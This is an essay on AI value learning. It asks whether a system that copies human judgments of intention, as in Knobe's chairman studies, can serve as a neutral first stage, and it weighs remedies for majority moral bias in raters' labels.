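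If a system copies how people separate wants from mistakes, it also matters which people it copies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A system that copied one group's judgments would therefore learn something about that group as well as about the person it was observing.

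### Inferring values from other values

Some recent work uses models of theory of mind to give a system more information about what people want. De Font-Reaulx points out that people's behavior can never reveal most of their preferences. For example, he has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so he has never had a chance to show that he wouldn't want one. Yet he is confident that the French president's cousin, whom he doesn't know, wouldn't want one either, because the cousin presumably values health. He argues that a system could similarly infer values it has never observed from values it already knows.

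He proposes a formula for this. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and an aching arm −0.5. A vaccination lowers her chance of flu from 25% to 5%, which is worth 2 points, but will certainly make her arm ache. If being vaccinated is worth nothing in itself, its total value is 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The system can therefore represent her as getting the shot to avoid the flu and despite the ache. De Font-Reaulx thinks that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead assign a reward to being vaccinated, and then fail to represent that she values not having the flu.

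For the chairman, the same formula gives the program a value of 5 for the profit and 0 for the environment, whether the environment is harmed or helped. But the formula doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it assumes that people's values fit together rationally. Someone has to decide what to infer when they don't, as with the mother who works every weekend.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's terrible cake. They then used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight the answers gave to three aims: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about one or both of these. When they told the language models to be informative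 or kind, the estimated weights changed as expected.

This method infers a trade-off from what a speaker says, whether or not the speaker was right to make it. But the researchers choose the possible aims beforehand. If a speaker wanted to hurt the baker, that aim wouldn't be among the three, and the method would attribute the cruelty to something else, perhaps a strong commitment to being informative.

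A language model could suggest a wider range of goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning. If the language model also estimates how likely each goal is, the human asymmetry could return. Suppose it reads the harm case and gives "wants to harm the environment" a probability of 0.8 because people call the harm intentional. An indifferent chairman and a hostile one would both start the profitable program, so inverse planning based on his choice will leave the probability at about 0.8.

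## Can human goal attribution serve as a neutral first stage?

We can write the case against it as a short argument:

1. Human goal attribution depends on moral judgment.
2. A system that copies human goal attribution inherits that dependence.
3. A neutral first stage may not depend on moral judgment.
4. Therefore, a system that copies human goal attribution can't be a neutral first stage.

The conclusion follows only if "depends on moral judgment" means the same thing each time. But an observer might use a moral judgment as a standard for applying a word, or only as evidence of what the agent is like.

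### Is the human capacity itself moral?

Psychologists often compare ordinary people to scientists. On this view, people have a morally neutral capacity for working out what others think and want, though anger, tact or something else sometimes distorts their answers. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues against this. If something were distorting neutral judgments, removing it should remove the asymmetry. But the asymmetry persisted in patients with blunted emotions and in people who could condemn the chairman in other ways. Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of the basic capacity people use to understand one another. On his model, an observer needs a default attitude to compare the chairman's with before she can say whether he was in favor of the harm. Moral considerations help set that default, so without them she couldn't reach any answer, even a neutral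 one.

Alexander, Mallon and Weinberg replied in *Competence* (2010) that Knobe needed other kinds of evidence to show where a competence ends and errors in using it begin. A distortion that nobody has managed to remove, they argued, may just be hard to remove. Knobe accepted that his talk of competence might be unhelpful and restated his claim. He now said that people have no separate, entirely non-moral capacity that could determine by itself whether an action was intentional.

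That still leaves room for a neutral step earlier in the process, as Stephen Stich and Tomasz Wysocki pointed out in a commentary on Knobe's article. Before an observer can compare the chairman's attitude with the default, she has to place it somewhere on the scale, and the default model doesn't imply that morality affects where she puts it. In Knobe's comparison with a teacher, a hard test lowers the score needed for an A, but it doesn't change anyone's score. A value-learning system needs the equivalent of the score, which is the attitude's position on the scale, rather than the judgment about whether the chairman acted intentionally.

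Knobe answers that people may never have a neutral score and may instead represent an attitude from the start only by its distance from the default. He says we would need to know what people use a neutral score for to decide whether they have one, since we can explain how they talk without it.

One possible use is prediction. Florian Cova, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob tested this with 40 people, in another commentary on the same article. After reading the harm or the help case, participants imagined the vice-president returning with three equally profitable programs. Program A has no effect on the environment, B harms it and C helps it. Nobody could ever prove that the company was responsible, and B and C each cost $10 more than A. Participants said which program the chairman would choose.

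| Predicted choice | Read the harm case | Read the help case |
|---|---|---|
| A (no effect) | 90% | 80% |
| B (harms the environment) | 0% | 10% |
| C (helps the environment) | 10% | 10% |

If the chairman had any real wish to harm the environment, he would spend $10 to do it, since the profits run to hundreds of millions. Nobody who read the harm case expected him to. This is good evidence that readers don't think he wants the harm, even if they say he had a "desire" to harm the environment or did so "intentionally."

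The sample is small, though. If about 20 people read each case, and 14% of all readers would expect the chairman to choose B, there is still about a 5% chance that none of those 20 would expect it. The chairman also says plainly what he cares about, so observers have much less freedom in interpreting him than in interpreting someone like Jim, whose feelings about race conflict with his beliefs. No experiment described here asks people to predict the behavior of someone like Jim.

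The philosopher Paul Egré makes a similar point about numbers, also in reply to Knobe. He and Cova told people about a fire in a school with ten children, in which five died and five escaped. Most people agreed that many children had died but did not agree that many had survived. The question "Did many children die?" prompts people to compare the number of deaths with how many should have died, while "How many children died?" has the same answer for everyone.

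"Intentionally" and "in favor of" seem to work like "many", so the first premise is well supported for these words. It has much less support as a claim about what people think a plain-spoken agent is aiming at.

### What would the system copy?

The second premise is most plausible for a system that learns to answer questions the way people do. Raimondi and colleagues tested several fine-tuned language models, and all of them rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones.

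Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, had called for tests of this kind and argued that the asymmetry could be useful as well as dangerous. A model that shares the asymmetry will draw inferences closer to a person's, which is better alignment on some views. In one of Street's examples, an assistant advises someone whose friend left them off an invitation list, and it may help if the assistant sees the slight as other people would. But most legal systems tie culpability to intent, so an attribution of intent can affect how the law treats someone. Street suggests that as models take on more responsibility, we may want to hold them to a more objective standard than people meet.

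The two aims conflict only if one answer has to serve both. A model could predict that most people would say the friend did it on purpose and separately estimate whether the friend meant to do it, and only the prediction would have to match how people use "on purpose."

People have found ways to keep their own moral judgments out of their descriptions, which suggests that a system could too. In *Scientists and the folk have the same concepts*, Levy (2010) explains how scientists can make neutral judgments even if they are ordinary people and Knobe is right about ordinary people. Levy argues that they do it collectively. When many people work on a problem, opposite biases can cancel out, though shared biases remain. More important, scientists have to put their data and theories into a form that others can use. They can then apply formal techniques, and methods such as double blinding, that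 filter out moral influences.

Levy accepts Knobe's account of the competence but denies that it defines the concept. He argues that scientists who judge causes neutrally aren't making a mistake, and that they take themselves to be using the ordinary concept of a cause. He concludes that the ordinary concept is neutral, even though people apply it in a morally loaded way. He suspects that most people would choose the neutral concept over an openly moral one.

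Nobody seems to have tested that suspicion, and Levy's argument is mainly about causation. It is less clear that any science has a neutral version of "intentionally" that ordinary speakers would recognize as their own. Still, a value-learning system can use a neutral concept whether or not it is the ordinary one. The formal definitions of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and by Ward and colleagues already do what Levy describes. Each provides an explicit test that a computer can apply without information about whether the outcome is good.

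Blinding human raters would be harder. If we told them that the chairman's program will affect "X", without revealing whether X is clean rivers or dirty ones, they would lose a legitimate clue to his goals, since most people want clean rivers. If we restored the clue by telling them how most people feel about X, the asymmetry would probably return. Something like this happened when Proft and colleagues told participants how the inhabitants of Zeik felt about blue flowers.

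The second premise is therefore true of a system trained to reproduce people's words, but not of every system that learns from people.

### How neutral does a first stage have to be?

Judging that an outcome is bad is different from knowing that most people think it is bad, so the third premise may be false even though it looks true by definition. A system can use the fact that few people want to pollute rivers without having a view about pollution. In *Person as moral scientist*, the psychologist Humphrey (2010) suggests that Knobe's participants do something like this, because they are good Bayesians who take account of what they already know. If this is right, as the "rational scientist" view holds, human goal attribution could depend on facts about a population's moral views and still be neutral, in that it would not require judging the outcome.

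We can test whether goal attribution is neutral by giving two observers the same evidence, including how common each desire is. If they reach different conclusions about a person's goals because they disagree about what is good, their method isn't neutral.

Knobe doubts that people would pass. He reports that when researchers vary how common a behavior is separately from whether it is wrong, wrongness still makes a difference. In the story about the receptionist's pens, people still said the professor caused the shortage after reading that professors always take pens and administrative assistants never do. This result concerns causes, not goals, so it is only indirect evidence.

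Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley, also replying to Knobe, suggest that expectations explain the whole effect and that morality matters only because it shapes them. In their test, a chess player moves her queen to set up a checkmate. In one version the move also captures her opponent's rook, and in the other it lets her opponent capture hers. She doesn't care which rooks are lost. Mandelbaum and Ripley expected more people to call the loss of her own rook intentional. The answers of 124 people leaned that way, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The chairman story gave a clear result with only 33 people from the same website. Either moral norms create stronger expectations than chess does, or expectations aren't the whole explanation.

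If the third premise ruled out every assumption that doesn't come from observation, no first stage could be neutral, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or what she does after glimpsing his cards, can't settle the question by itself, because an agent could love Bob and still behave in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. We ignore this possibility because such an agent doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

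Armstrong nevertheless calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People interpret one another with similar assumptions, and usually agree on things like whether someone is angry or whether alcohol has impaired her judgment. Designers could extract these shared assumptions and give them to the system.

Armstrong also imagines an observer who lacks them. An alien studies humans and concludes, because her own species works this way, that people are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion. She sees humans praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then keep serving them, which seems to confirm her theory. If someone calmly takes her aside to explain her mistake, she politely agrees but ignores the correction, because she thinks calm private remarks shouldn't be taken seriously.

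To correct her mistake, the alien needs a better assumption about when people mean what they say, which is not a moral assumption. A neutral first stage can include it, so the third premise should exclude only assumptions about what is good.

Readers of the poker post objected that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than learning their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but thought neither was impossible. People share these assumptions least where they disagree about morality, which is a bigger problem for neutrality. The Mormons and the people in the Manhattan park presumably agreed about what anger looks like, but not about what Susan valued.

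### Three kinds of harm

A first stage that isn't neutral could make a system predict behavior wrongly. If the system takes "he harmed the environment intentionally" to mean that harm was the chairman's goal, it will expect him to pay the extra $10 for program B, even though the people who supplied the label would not. This mistake matters in practice. A small pollution tax would be enough to deter an indifferent chairman, because he would switch to a harmless program that was slightly cheaper. A chairman who wanted the harm would need a stronger deterrent.

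The system could also attribute the wrong values to people whose actions the observers dislike. Suppose a wood lies between two towns. In one, nearly everyone thinks hunting is a precious tradition, and in the other, nearly everyone thinks it is cruel. A developer, Ana, builds houses that end hunting in the wood. She knew this would happen, but says she doesn't care about hunting and just wants to build houses. If people in both towns follow the usual pattern, most in the hunting town will say she ended the hunting intentionally, and most in the other town will say she didn't.

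Suppose the shares are 80% and 20%, and the simple system from the chairman example receives the answers. It uses the same starting probability and the same assumptions about how often people say "yes".

| Who answers | "Yes" answers | Probability that ending the hunt was her goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people from the hunting town | 8 | 99.7% |
| 10 people from the other town | 2 | About 1 in 7.5 million |
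| 20 people from each town | 20 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 30 from the hunting town, 10 from the other | 26 | 99.96% |

Ana's state of mind is the same in every row. The system is right about her when the towns have equal numbers of raters, but only by luck. When three quarters of the raters come from the hunting town, the system becomes almost certain of something false. What it infers that Ana wanted depends on the majority's moral views. This would most harm people with minority values, because their ordinary projects more often have side effects that the majority dislikes.

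Real groups differ in this way. According to Knobe, people who disagree about whether it is wrong to harm the environment also disagree about whether the chairman harmed it intentionally. In a study of causal judgments, opponents of abortion were more likely than supporters of abortion rights to see a woman's decision to seek an abortion as a cause of what happened afterward.

When people are torn, the error can go the other way, because observers tend to credit them with values the observers approve of. A system that copied the Bible study group would conclude that Susan values waiting until marriage, and might try to help her wait, even though she believes premarital sex is acceptable.

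Finally, the system could count the same moral judgment twice. A second stage that evaluates people's wants would probably treat aiming at a harm as worse than accepting it. Suppose it gives 3 points of blame for knowingly causing a harm and 3 more for aiming at it. The chairman should get 3. But if the first stage labels the harm as his aim because the raters thought it was bad, he gets 6. The badness of the harm then counts twice, once openly in the second stage and once hidden in what looks like a fact about his mind. If the second stage also gave less weight to the wishes of people who want to harm others, Ana's wish to build houses would count for less in the hunting town than in the other town.

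### Remedies and their costs

Designers could ask raters separately what the agent knew, what she was aiming at and how much she cared. Psychologists have tested parts of this approach. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people rarely chose "intentionally" for a bad side effect when they could choose "knowingly" instead. The choice among three programs may be an even better way to ask about aims, because it avoids words like "desire", but someone has to invent suitable choices for each case. Answers to direct questions will probably still show some asymmetry, since people rate both the chairman's knowledge and his desire higher in the harm case. Separate questions also can't settle which of Jim's attitudes represents him. A neutral first stage could record that he believes one thing and feels drawn to another. The second stage would then need a way to handle the conflict, which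 is harder than promoting a single list of wants.

A second remedy is to keep the biased labels and model the bias, as *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* does in outline. For Ana, the system would need a separate setting for each town, because the towns disagree about whether ending the hunt is bad. It could then infer her goal by comparing the two towns' answers. If Ana had been trying to end the hunt, most people in both towns would say she ended it intentionally. Since most people say so only in the hunting town, she probably wasn't trying to end it.

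This remedy requires knowing each observer's norms, and asking observers may not reveal them. Knobe thinks the moral appraisals that affect these judgments are fast and unconscious. Someone who wants to belong among liberal intellectuals may sincerely condemn sexism while her judgments of intention reflect different values. Proft and colleagues came closest to testing the remedy when they measured default attitudes separately from judgments of intentional action. None of the work described here has used such measurements to infer an agent's actual goal.

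Learning from choices avoids the raters' moral vocabulary, and it is the only one of these remedies that engineers have tested at large scale, on 110 million Google Maps trips. It works badly for rare decisions, outcomes the person may not have foreseen, and people who often act against their own wishes. Designers still have to define what counts as a mistake, so their moral views, rather than the raters', could affect what the system learns.

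The last option is to accept a value-laden reading and say so. Armstrong comes close to this when he argues that human values don't exist independently of how people interpret one another, and that the assumptions behind those interpretations are part of the definition of human values. Stating such assumptions openly would depart from common practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. They want researchers to state their philosophical commitments, and they warn that replacing human raters with language models may close off other ways for people to contest the values a model learns.

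Nobody seems to have tested whether people would accept a system that works this way. Its output would have to include whose reading it uses, as in "people in the hunting town would say that Ana ended the hunt intentionally". Both towns could accept that sentence as true, but it describes the hunting town's judgment, so the towns would still have no shared description of what Ana wants.
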